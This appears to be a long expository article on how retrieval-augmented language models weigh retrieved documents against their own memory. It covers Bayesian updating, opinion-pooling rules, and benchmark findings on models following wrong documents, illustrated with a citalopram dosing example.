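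If the model and a retrieved page support different answers to a question with two candidate answers, the page's answer is more likely to be correct exactly when the page's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. This assumes that the page is equally reliable whichever answer is correct.

A page is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong, because a mistaken page is then less likely to land on any particular answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out the general case. If a source is right with probability *r* and spreads its errors evenly over the other *n* − 1 answers, the likelihood ratio is

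$$\frac{r}{1-r} \times (n-1)$$

With four possible answers, a 70% page has a likelihood ratio of 7. (*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses this four-option version as a benchmark, and found that two language models' responses to a source's stated accuracy didn't match it.)

Errors are seldom spread evenly. When a page about citalopram is wrong, the most likely reason is that it is old, and old pages give 60 mg. Suppose pages state 40 mg 70% of the time if 40 mg is correct, but only 2% of the time if 60 mg is correct. A page stating 40 mg then has a likelihood ratio of 35 for that dose and raises its probability to 0.90. A page stating 60 mg has a likelihood ratio of only 0.98/0.30 = 3.3 for 60 mg. A single reliability score for the website would not capture this difference.

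### Where the calculation goes wrong

An error in the inputs can reverse the answer. The most obvious one is overconfidence. If the model's 0.8 should have been 0.6, the prior odds for 40 mg are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and the 70% page raises them to 1.56. The probability of 40 mg is then 0.61 instead of 0.37, so the system should switch to 40 mg.

Someone who discovers the overconfidence afterwards doesn't have to start again. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, a study of whether models update consistently, give a formula that carries a corrected prior through to the final answer:

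$$\text{corrected final odds} = \text{final odds} \times \frac{\text{corrected prior odds}}{\text{original prior odds}}$$

Here the formula gives 0.58 × 0.67/0.25 = 1.56, as before. It corrects only the prior, so any mistake the model made in judging the page remains.

A second error is to count copies as separate evidence. Suppose the search returns two pages that state 40 mg, each right 70% of the time, and the software treats them as independent. It multiplies the odds by 2.33 twice, and the probability that 40 mg is correct rises from 0.2 to 0.58. But if one site copied the other, the second page adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 0.37, its value after the first page.

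Partial copying falls in between. If the second site copies the first half the time and otherwise checks independently, it repeats a correct dose with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and a wrong one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Its likelihood ratio is 1.31, which raises the probability of 40 mg from 0.37 to 0.43.

Independence matters because agreement between independent sources is strong evidence. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann define the coherence of a set of information by how much it increases our confidence when the reports come from independent, partly reliable sources. An odd consequence, which they discuss in *Testimony* (2003), is that we can be more confident in an implausible report from several independent witnesses than in a plausible one.

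Suppose two pages on an unfamiliar drug are each right 70% of the time, and both give the dose as 40 mg, which had a prior probability of 0.2. They could both be wrong in the same way, because 40 is a common round number. If a mistaken page gives 40 mg 30% of the time, the probability that 40 mg is correct rises to 0.94. If both pages instead give 37.5 mg, which had a prior of only 0.02 but which a mistaken page would give just 1% of the time, its probability rises above 0.99, because two pages are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently. If one page copied the other, the probability of 37.5 mg rises only to 0.83.

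The third error is to treat a page from the model's training data as entirely new evidence. If the page that states 40 mg was in the training data, the model's probability of 0.2 for 40 mg already reflects it. If the model learned everything the page had to offer, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.2. Usually the model learns only part of a page, so retrieving it should still count as some evidence, but nobody can determine how much from the model's weights.

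This error does more harm when the page agrees with the model. Suppose the model learned 60 mg from the old label and the software retrieves that same label, which it rates 95% reliable. Treating the two as independent raises the probability of 60 mg from 0.8 to 0.99, even though the dose is wrong and both came from the same outdated label. Kawada and Kellis make the general point that, among sources with the same error rate, the worst for a given model is one that makes the mistakes the model already tends to make.

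Software can also count the prior twice if it asks the model to rate the page, because the model may give a lower rating to a page that contradicts its memory, and the software then multiplies by the prior from that same memory. If this squared the prior odds, the 70% page would leave 40 mg at 0.13 instead of 0.37. In Kawada and Kellis' formula, the shift from the evidence depends only on the source, because the prior odds already include the model's view. Disagreement with a well-founded memory is a good reason to trust the publisher's next page less, but the calculation for the current page already accounts for it.

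### Raising the evidence to a power below one

A common repair for double counting is to shrink every piece of evidence by raising its likelihood to a power α, usually below one. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose this for a controller, a separate program that calls language models and tools and keeps track of the probabilities. Each source has its own exponent, and sources that have predicted past outcomes well get larger ones. In log-odds, which turn multiplication into addition, the rule for a series of results with one shared exponent is

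$$\log(\text{final odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \alpha \sum_t \log(\text{likelihood ratio}_t)$$

With α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with α = 0 the system ignores the evidence. The right value for two identical copies is 0.5, since each page then counts as half. It is about 0.66 for the half-copied pair above and 0.1 for ten copies of one press release.

The correct exponent depends on how much the pages overlap, so a fixed one will often be wrong. With α = 0.35, a single independent page that is right 95% of the time raises the probability of 40 mg to only 0.41, so the system keeps the wrong dose.

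Murphy (2026) tested the idea outside medicine in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, using a system that searches the web and forecasts yes-or-no questions. After each search, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. The software added 0.5 to each rating to avoid dividing by zero, then used their ratio in place of the likelihood ratio. For example, ratings of 8 and 2 give 8.5/2.5 = 3.4. Raising this to the power 0.35 reduces it to 1.5.

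Murphy scored the forecasts with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always gives 50% scores 50. On 80 questions, the prior alone scored 63.08. The best explicit version, which summarised the search results and considered the earlier ones, scored 65.73 with an exponent of 0.35. When the language model read the same evidence and gave a new probability itself, it scored 70.38.

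The explicit method did worse even though Murphy chose each exponent on the same questions used for scoring, which should have raised its score. In two versions that used the raw search text, the best exponent was 0.05, and in another it was zero, meaning that the forecasts were best when they ignored the search results. Exponents that low are more likely due to ratings that contained little usable information than to overlap between results. Asking directly for a likelihood ratio was even worse, because the numbers were inflated and often favored the wrong outcome.

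This is evidence against one way of estimating likelihoods, not against Bayes' rule. It suggests that using a poorly estimated likelihood ratio can be worse than relying on the model's unaided judgement.

### The case for Bayes' rule, premise by premise

The argument for the rule rests on three assumptions, each of which can be challenged: the system's probabilities are coherent, its prior is usable, and the reliability of its sources and the dependence between them are known. If these hold, the final probability follows from the definition of conditional probability.

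Coherence requires, among other things, that the probabilities of rival answers add up to no more than one. There is good reason to want coherence because, as Atwell and colleagues note, the statistician Savage derived Bayesian reasoning from axioms about rational choice. But a language model asked separately about each dose might give a probability of 0.8 to 60 mg and 0.5 to 40 mg, which add up to 1.3. Papamarkou and colleagues also cite tests in which models' predictions violated conditions that Bayesian predictions should satisfy when the order of the data is irrelevant.

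They answer that the controller can be coherent even if the language model isn't. For instance, it could rescale 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.62 and 0.38, which sum to 1. This rescaling alone is enough for the 70% page to win, with a probability of 0.59, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate. Atwell and colleagues explicitly distinguish consistency from calibration, because a model can update perfectly from a bad starting point.

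The prior has to be roughly calibrated and give the right answer some probability. If the system assigns probability only to 40 and 60 mg, no evidence can lead it to 20 mg, the maximum for patients older than 60, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. The system should therefore reserve some probability for answers it hasn't listed.

A model's confidence in its medical knowledge is hard to calibrate, but a calibration error changes the chosen dose only if it moves that confidence from one side of the page's reliability to the other. With the page that is 95% reliable, 40 mg is the better choice whether the model's confidence in 60 mg should be 0.8 or 0.6. Calibration matters most when the available sources are about as reliable as the model's memory.

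Source reliability is a more serious problem. Nobody knows how probable a particular page of text would be if 40 mg were the right dose. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) raise a similar difficulty about a reader who comes across a columnist's forecast. The reader should apply Bayes' rule if possible, but may never have considered how much weight that columnist's opinion deserves.

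Papamarkou and colleagues reply that a system can learn this from past cases with known outcomes, but it needs many of them. If a clinic checks 40 pages from a website and finds 28 correct, it would estimate the site's accuracy at 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. If the accuracy were 56%, the page would raise the probability of 40 mg to 0.24, and if it were 84%, to 0.57. The clinic's best estimate of that probability is still 0.37, but it can't be confident that a larger check would leave the verdict unchanged.

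Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy, because sources can be dependent even when neither copies the other. Suppose the clinic thinks a publisher is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that its pages are right 95% of the time if it is careful and 45% if it is careless. One page from this publisher is right 70% of the time on average, so it raises the probability of 40 mg to 0.37, as before. Two pages that agree would raise it to 0.58 if they were independent. But the publisher could be careless, which would make both pages less reliable, and averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.48. The same reasoning applies to repeated calls to one language model, because they share the model's flaws.

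A controller can enforce coherence, and calibration questions can improve the prior, but the reliability and dependence of the evidence still have to be estimated. It is therefore sensible to apply Bayes' rule with a range of plausible values for both, and a pharmacist should decide if the chosen dose changes within that range.

### Deferring, averaging and pooling logarithms

Other rules need fewer estimates. The table applies five of them to the model that gives 60 mg a probability of 0.8. Each figure is the resulting probability of the dose stated on the page.

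| Rule | Page says 40 mg, right 70% of the time | Page says 40 mg, right 95% | Page says 60 mg, right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Bayes' rule with an exponent of 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Always defer to the page | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Average the logarithms | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Always deferring to the source is easy to explain and audit, and it needs no estimate of the model's confidence. This rule is also nearly always right when the source is a current drug label and the question is what the label says. But it discards the model's knowledge even when that knowledge is better than the source. Kawada and Kellis prove that no rule based on the source alone can be optimal if the source is better than the model on some questions and worse on others.

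For example, suppose common and rare questions are equally frequent, the model is right on 95% of the common ones and 50% of the rare ones, and the page is right on 70% of both. Always deferring to the page gives 70% accuracy, and never deferring gives 72.5%. Deferring only on the rare questions gives 82.5%.

Averaging is the oldest rule for combining opinions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. It is robust to a single absurd probability, which can shift the result by no more than its weight. When there are more than two possible answers, it is also the only rule that preserves unanimous opinions and makes the combined probability of each event depend only on the individual probabilities of that event.

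Averaging can lower the system's confidence even when the evidence supports the model's answer, as the last column of the table shows. The model is 80% confident in 60 mg, and a page that is right more often than not also supports 60 mg, yet the average falls to 0.75. Independent support should make the system more confident. Dietrich and List conclude that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure for a group of people, but not as a way of finding the truth. That justification carries little weight here because a page is not owed fair treatment.

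Weights don't fully solve this. A clinic might want to trust a page more about one dose than about another, but the combined probabilities may then not add up to one. If the 70% page gets a weight of 0.9 on 40 mg and 0.5 on 60 mg, the combined probabilities are 0.65 and 0.55, which add up to 1.2.

The order of the pages can also matter. A system that averages its current probability with that of each new page would raise its probability for 40 mg from 0.2 to 0.45 and then to 0.70 if it read the 70% page before the 95% page, but it would end at 0.64 if it read them in the reverse order. Bayes' rule gives 0.92 in either order. A running average of all the opinions would fix this simple case, but Pettigrew and Weisberg show that order matters again when sources address different but related questions.

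They prove that, among rules meeting four conditions, only one always gives the same final beliefs in either order. For a model's probability *p* and a source's probability *q* it is

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

This formula combines 40% and 80% into 73%, whereas averaging them gives 60%. It has the same form as Bayes' theorem, and with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.7 it gives the familiar 0.37. One of the conditions is that swapping the two opinions doesn't change the result, which suits equally competent sources. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't claim the rule is best in every situation.

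Multiplying the odds from two opinions also assumes that the opinions have no common starting point, or that the system corrects for it. Suppose two language models each give 60 mg a probability of 0.8, and both started from a background belief of 0.7. Multiplying their odds gives 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 0.94, but this counts the background belief twice. Following Dietrich and List, we should divide the product by the background odds once, which gives odds of 16/2.33 = 6.9, or a probability of 0.87.

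Pooling logarithms averages the log-odds when there are two answers. With equal weights, it is like Bayes' rule with an exponent of 0.5 on both the page and the memory. Its main advantage is that evidence everyone receives leads to the same result whether the system includes it before or after combining the opinions. Dietrich and List argue that it suits people who share exactly the same information but interpret it differently, while multiplying suits people with separate, private information. Its justification isn't entirely settled. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg raise several objections to one argument for it and amend another.

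A model and a web page usually fit neither description. Their information overlaps, since the model has read many similar pages, but the page may contain an update that the model never saw. Dietrich and List say that neither rule is justified as it stands in such cases. This leaves a range of defensible values. For the 70% page, the range is 0.37 to 0.43, so the model should keep 60 mg. For the 95% page, the range is 0.69 to 0.83, so the model should switch.

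### Ranking sources by strength of evidence

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or small samples, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

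A retrieval system could use this approach by following the highest-rated source. This has an advantage over Bayes' rule with badly estimated inputs, because a hundred websites that copy one another can't outweigh a good trial, and nobody has to work out which ones copied. The ratings also reflect expert judgement about study design, which a website's past accuracy doesn't capture.

But a ranking doesn't account for how much weaker the lower sources are or how many of them agree. Suppose one page that is right 80% of the time gives a dose of 60 mg, and three independent pages, each right 70% of the time, give 40 mg. The three pages have a combined likelihood ratio of 12.7, against 4 for the single page. Starting from even odds, 40 mg therefore has a probability of 0.76, but a system that follows the top-ranked source would choose 60 mg.

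GRADE also rates the evidence for a treatment's effect, not the accuracy of a web page, so an outdated label that cites excellent trials could outrank the current one. A highly rated claim can still be wrong, as the medical reversals in Tayebi Arasteh's collection show.

The ratings can still help if a clinic converts them into probabilities. It could collect older claims with a high rating, calculate the fraction that later evidence upheld, and do the same for claims with a low rating. It could then use these fractions as estimates of reliability in Bayes' rule.

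Dietrich and List describe a method, proposed by Morris in 1974, that takes counting further. An observer treats every opinion as a piece of evidence and estimates how probable that combination of opinions would be under each possible answer. Here, the observer would treat the model's 0.8 as one more report with its own record of errors. The method handles overconfidence, unreliable pages and overlap together, but it needs a probability for every combination of opinions, and Dietrich and List say it is unclear where those probabilities would come from.

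A clinic could directly estimate how often one kind of page is right when it disagrees with a particular model. It would collect past questions on which the model was about 80% confident and a page of that kind disagreed, then count how often the page was right. If the page was right in 22 of 50 cases, the clinic should give its answer a probability of about 0.44. The margin of error is about 14 points, so 50 cases are too few to show which answer to prefer.

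## What models do when memory and documents disagree

Most systems leave the model to combine a retrieved page with its memory, although software could do this using Bayes' rule. How much the page changes the answer then depends on the model's training. Researchers measure this by asking each question with and without a document that contradicts the model's original answer.

### Two opposite errors

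A model shows context bias when it follows a wrong document over a correct memory. For example, it may correctly remember that the maximum daily dose of citalopram is 40 mg, but answer 60 mg after retrieving the old label. Prior bias is the reverse error, in which the model remembers 60 mg and still gives that answer after retrieving the current label.

A test of how models handle conflicts between memory and documents needs some cases where the document is right and some where it is wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) points out that a model can get a perfect score by ignoring the documents if they are all wrong. It can also get a perfect score by copying the documents if they are all right.

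The same problem affects a measure in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific questions. Its parametric suppression rate is the share of correct closed-book answers that a model loses once it starts retrieving documents:

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{|\text{correct without documents and incorrect with them}|}{|\text{correct without documents}|}$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly from memory. Retrieval then makes 10 of those answers wrong and corrects 30 of the 40 the model originally got wrong. The number of correct answers rises from 60 to 80, even though the suppression rate is 17% (10 of 60).

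### How often models follow a wrong document

ClashEval contains 1,294 questions. Of these, 249 are about drug doses, and the rest cover news, sports records, dates, names and places. For the dose questions, Wu and colleagues took pages from UpToDate, a reference site for doctors, and had GPT-4o write questions with answers in milligrams. They then made ten altered copies of each page, multiplying the dose by factors from 0.1 to 10.

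One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the original page gave 30 mg. The model switched to 30 mg when it received that page, and to 45 mg when it received an altered version that gave 45 mg. It kept its answer of 20 mg when the altered page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

The table shows what six models did when only their memory or only the document was correct. In the remaining cases, the model's answer matched neither.

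| Model | Only memory correct: followed the document | Only memory correct: kept memory | Only document correct: followed the document | Only document correct: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% | 4% |

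All six models showed far more context bias than prior bias. GPT-4o and Claude Opus were equally good at accepting a correct document, but GPT-4o followed a wrong one about twice as often. The models date from 2024. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more wrong documents than a normal search would return, so the rates show how models handle a conflict, not how often retrieval misleads people.

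Altered pages may also differ from the wrong pages that a real search finds. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using real web pages. It contains 920 pairs of pages that give opposite answers to a health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Each pair comes with an answer based on scientific evidence. GPT-4o answered 77.5% of the questions correctly from memory, 97.5% when given the correct page and 64.5% when given the wrong one.

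The study doesn't give GPT-4o's bias rates, but these totals set limits on them. The wrong page must have cost the model between 17% and 46% of its correct answers. With the correct page, the model can have kept at most 11% of its wrong answers. GPT-4o therefore showed more context bias than prior bias here too, though probably less context bias than in ClashEval. (The prompt told it to answer from the page, so when it followed a wrong page it was also following instructions.)

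Two smaller models seemed to show the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 8B stayed wrong in 66.5% of the cases where only the page was correct, and a wrong page misled it in 58.7% of the cases where its memory was correct. For Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama with extra medical training, the rates were 38.3% and 31.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models are more likely to fail by relying on memory than by following a misleading page.

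However, the questions had only two possible answers, so a model that misread a correct page would give the same wrong answer as one that relied on its memory. The pages averaged 2,347 words, and Llama's accuracy fell from 77.9% without a page to 70.0% with the correct one. Reliance on memory can't explain that drop, because a model that always kept its original answer would have stayed at 77.9%. Poor reading probably accounts for at least some of the apparent prior bias.

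When GPT-4o received both pages at once, it was correct 94.5% of the time if the correct page came first and 81.1% if the wrong page did. Meditron3-8B was an exception in the health study, with nearly the same accuracy in either order. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) also reports a preference for earlier evidence, in a set of 5,781 artificial conflicts. Its analysis of activations suggests that the models often detect the conflict but still give the earlier text too much weight.

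### Confidence and the size of the error

A system should follow a document less often when it has good reason to be confident in its own answer. The models in ClashEval did this, but only weakly. For every rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the closed-book answer, they followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the model and the subject. Even with a drop of 4.5 points per step, a model that was 90% confident would follow the document only 36 points less often than one that was 10% confident.

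This confidence is also a poor guide to whether a drug dose is correct. GPT-4o's closed-book answers to the dose questions had an average probability of 82%, but only 58% were correct. If the model had kept its confident answers more often when documents disagreed, it would therefore have kept many wrong doses along with the right ones.

The models also followed a document less often when its figure was further from the truth. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less often than GPT-4o. Resistance to large errors helps protect against a misplaced decimal point, but an outdated label usually contains a plausible number. The old citalopram limit of 60 mg is 1.5 times the current one, and GPT-4o accepted an altered page that raised the olanzapine dose by the same factor, from 30 to 45 mg.

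### Choosing an answer by its probability

Because confidence carries some information, Wu and colleagues tried using it to choose between the two answers:

1. Ask the question without the document and average the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
2. Ask it again with the document and do the same.
3. Use the closed-book answer if its average is higher, and the other answer if not.

This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of conflict, 33% and 90%) to 69.3%. But the comparison usually favored the answer based on the document, because answers given with a document nearly all had very high probabilities, while the probabilities of closed-book answers were spread almost evenly.

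The improved version compares percentile ranks instead of raw probabilities. Suppose a model's closed-book answer has a probability of 0.90, which is higher than 80% of its other closed-book answers. With the document, the model gives a different answer with a probability of 0.97, which is higher than only 30% of its other answers with documents. The first method chooses the answer with the document because its probability is higher, while the improved version chooses the closed-book answer because its percentile rank is higher.

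Percentile ranks raised accuracy to 75.4% for GPT-4o, from 53.9% to 70.1% for GPT-3.5, and from 50.0% to 64.9% for Llama 3. For GPT-4o, randomly replacing answers with closed-book ones until prior bias was equally high gave an accuracy of 57.5%, so the ranks help identify which answers to replace.

The drawback was more prior bias, which rose from 2.1% to 8.5% for GPT-4o, while context bias fell from 30.4% to 10.7%. These percentages are out of all conflicts of both kinds, so they are half the rates within each kind. GPT-4o kept its wrong memory in about 17% of cases where only the document was correct, up from 4%, and followed the document in about 21% of cases where only its memory was correct, down from 61%.

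Whether the correction helps depends on how often the documents are right. If we count only these two errors, it reduces GPT-4o's total error when documents are right in fewer than about 75% of conflicts. With a well-maintained collection of guidelines that is right in 95% of conflicts, the correction would raise the total from about 7% to 17%.

### Wording, instructions and earlier benchmarks

Earlier tests gave conflicting results on how often models follow a document that contradicts their memory. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time. In a later study by Xie and colleagues, a language model wrote whole passages supporting a wrong answer, and the tested models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites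 both figures and argues that they differ because of how coherent the passages were.

The examples make this plausible. In one of Longpre and colleagues' altered passages, Mary Quant, a fashion designer, guards the gates of heaven, but everything else still describes Saint Peter. Xie and colleagues' passage falsely names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, but every sentence supports the claim. However, Jeripity Venkata didn't test coherence directly, and the two studies also used different models.

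Both benchmarks used false documents against correct memories. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead gave models real, correct passages on questions they had answered wrongly from memory. Three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the question set. They were more likely to keep the wrong answer if it also appeared in the passage. A notice that the maximum dose of citalopram has fallen from 60 mg to 40 mg mentions both doses, so a model that remembers 60 mg could keep that answer after reading it.

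Jeripity Venkata's own experiment shows how much the setting matters for newer models. It paired each of 450 trivia questions with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often five models adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence placed before the question | Model had already answered in an earlier turn | Prompt said to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
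| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

(The last column covers 100 of the questions. In the middle column, DeepSeek gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.)

The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory, so some switches in the table replaced an answer that was already wrong and are not context bias. A version of the test that included the model's earlier answer in the same prompt separates these from switches away from correct answers. In that version, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 93%.

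These models can accept a document's error even when they are able to recognize it. A change of instruction reduced GPT-5.5's acceptance of the same sentence from near-total to 6%. The memory was still available, and the model was probably treating the sentence by default as a premise supplied by the user. Users often want this, but when a retrieval system inserts pages automatically, the model defers in the same way to pages nobody has checked.

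However, instructions do not always work dependably. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge and gave it full passages. It chose its remembered answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, but only 33.7% of the time when a plausible passage disagreed. With an implausible passage, it chose its remembered answer 71.8% of the time. These results may differ from those of the trivia experiment because Sun and colleagues chose questions for which real sources support more than one answer.

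GPT-5.2 used passages it should have ignored, but it also relied on its memory when it should have followed the passage. When the task was to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if it matched the model's memory.

Adding more documents also changes how often models follow a retrieved page. When Wu and colleagues added four pages on related topics, GPT-4o followed the wrong page in 38% of cases instead of 58%, while its use of correct pages fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus lost more than it gained, following wrong pages 24% of the time instead of 29%, but correct ones 78% instead of 90%.

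### Absurd evidence: faithful or unsafe

A model isn't always wrong to follow a false document. If someone asks what a trial found, an accurate summary is a correct answer even if the trial was fraudulent. But the same summary could harm someone who wants to know whether the treatment works.

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of clinical trials. Each question compared two treatments and came with the relevant trial reports. The researchers replaced one treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison, which gave 809 altered cases. They asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the outcome was higher, lower or the same, with "uncertain" as a fourth option.

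Without the trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often, so their stored knowledge gave some signal that the treatments were odd. With the reports, they gave much the same answers as they had for the real treatments. In one response, a model calculated how many patients had started HIV treatment in "the ladder arm" of a trial. In another, a model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material. None of the 1,600 responses checked was a refusal.

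Prompting the models to be sceptical helped only a little. Each model answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Warning models about implausible evidence, or showing them their own closed-book answer beside the evidence, also had small effects in the two models tested.

To see how the evidence displaced the model's knowledge, Mo and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish treatments from everyday objects in Qwen2.5 7B. They then applied it to the word "toaster" throughout an altered trial report. After about six mentions, the probe classified the toaster as a treatment. This didn't happen when they inserted the word into random sentences from other trials, so medical text alone wasn't enough. This is a case study of one word in one small model, though, and they had trained the probe on words without surrounding text.

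The results with made-up words are the least clearly failures. The name of a drug approved this month is just as unfamiliar to a model trained last year, and a model that rejected all unfamiliar names couldn't use evidence about any new drug. A poison is different because the model already has information about it that matters to the reader.

Mo and colleagues don't say how a model should respond in every case, but a model can report the evidence and question it in the same answer. For example, it could say that the trials report a benefit from cocaine, but that cocaine is dangerous and the reports look wrong. It is troubling that the models so rarely added this warning, even when they could answer in their own words.

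### Correct documents that models use incompletely

A model can rely on a correct document and still get the answer wrong. In Kortukov and colleagues' study, models replaced an average of about 21% of their wrong answers with different wrong answers, roughly ten times as many as they kept. In ClashEval, the correct page raised GPT-4o's accuracy on drug doses from 58% to 86% and Claude Opus's from 57% to 83%. Both models did worse on doses than on any of the other five subjects, perhaps because a drug page lists several doses for different conditions and patients.

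The largest study of this problem is Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. In the main test, 14 models received the old recommendation and passages from the new guideline, then wrote an updated recommendation. GPT-5 graded each response on three questions:

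1. Does it recognise the change, by reflecting its general direction or meaning?
2. Is it clinically correct under the new guideline?
3. Does it fully incorporate the change, with every clinically important detail?

A response might give the lowered citalopram limit of 40 mg but leave out the 20 mg limit for patients over 60. It would then include only part of the change, and an older patient could take twice the maximum dose for their age.

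| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14. Larger models usually did better, but every model recognised far more changes than it fully incorporated.

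Retention of the old recommendation explains little of this gap. Qwen3 4B, the only model that Zeng and colleagues examined in detail, kept outdated content in 5.9% of its responses. A stronger instruction to prioritise the new guideline reduced this to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation went from 58.5% to 59.3%, a change within the margin of error.

Length seems to matter more. The longer the new recommendation, the less likely Qwen3 was to include all of it. The prompt asked for a concise answer, so some omissions may reflect brevity rather than misunderstanding.

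Many omissions are harmless, but some are not. Two doctors reviewed 300 of the responses and judged that 144 didn't fully incorporate the change. Of these, 61 were clinically wrong. The sample deliberately overrepresented certain kinds of revision, so the proportion may differ in the full set.

ChronoEvo included the old recommendation in the prompt, so it is not a pure test of memory against documents. It also contains no false guidelines, so a model that copied every new passage in full would have done very well.

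### Too much trust, too little, or incomplete use

A study's design limits which failures it can find. Mo and colleagues used false evidence and found that models relied on it too much, while Zeng and colleagues used correct evidence and found that models did not fully use it. ClashEval and HealthContradict include both correct and wrong documents, and in both, GPT-4o relied on documents too much far more often than too little.

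But how often errors occur in practice also depends on how often the documents are wrong. The table applies GPT-4o's ClashEval rates to three collections of documents. Each figure is a share of all conflicts in which either the memory or the document is correct.

| Share of conflicts in which the document is correct | Follows a wrong document | Keeps a wrong memory | Gives neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
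| 50% | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| 80% | 12% | 3% | 6% |
| 95% | 3% | 4% | 6% |

Trusting documents too much causes by far the most errors when the documents are unreliable. When documents are right in 95% of conflicts, the most common error is an answer that matches neither the document nor the model's memory, and GPT-4o sticks to a wrong answer from memory about as often as it follows a wrong document. ClashEval's short answers leave little room for the omissions that ChronoEvo found, so incomplete use of documents would probably account for a larger share of the errors in longer clinical advice.

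Large models therefore probably don't fail mainly by trusting documents too little. Small models may, but the best evidence for that comes from yes-or-no questions, which can't distinguish a model that keeps to its remembered answer from one that misreads the document. For a clinic that searches the open web, the priority is to stop wrong pages from overriding correct memories. For a clinic that retrieves only current guidelines, telling the model to trust them more would help little, and checking that the answer includes every condition and exception on the page would help more.

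## When looking something up helps and when it harms

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 implies that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. (Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey had the idea in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.) But models often follow wrong documents, so a system might do better to answer some questions from memory. Good's proof is valid, so if retrieval lowers accuracy, either one of the theorem's premises is false or the system started from wrong probabilities.

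### Good's argument

Suppose someone has to choose an act *a* from a fixed menu, and the value of each act depends on which hypothesis *h* is true. Before choosing, they can make an observation *e*. In slightly different notation from that of Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, Good's inequality is

$$\sum_{e} \max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h, e)\,U(a, h) \;\geq\; \max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h)\,U(a, h)$$

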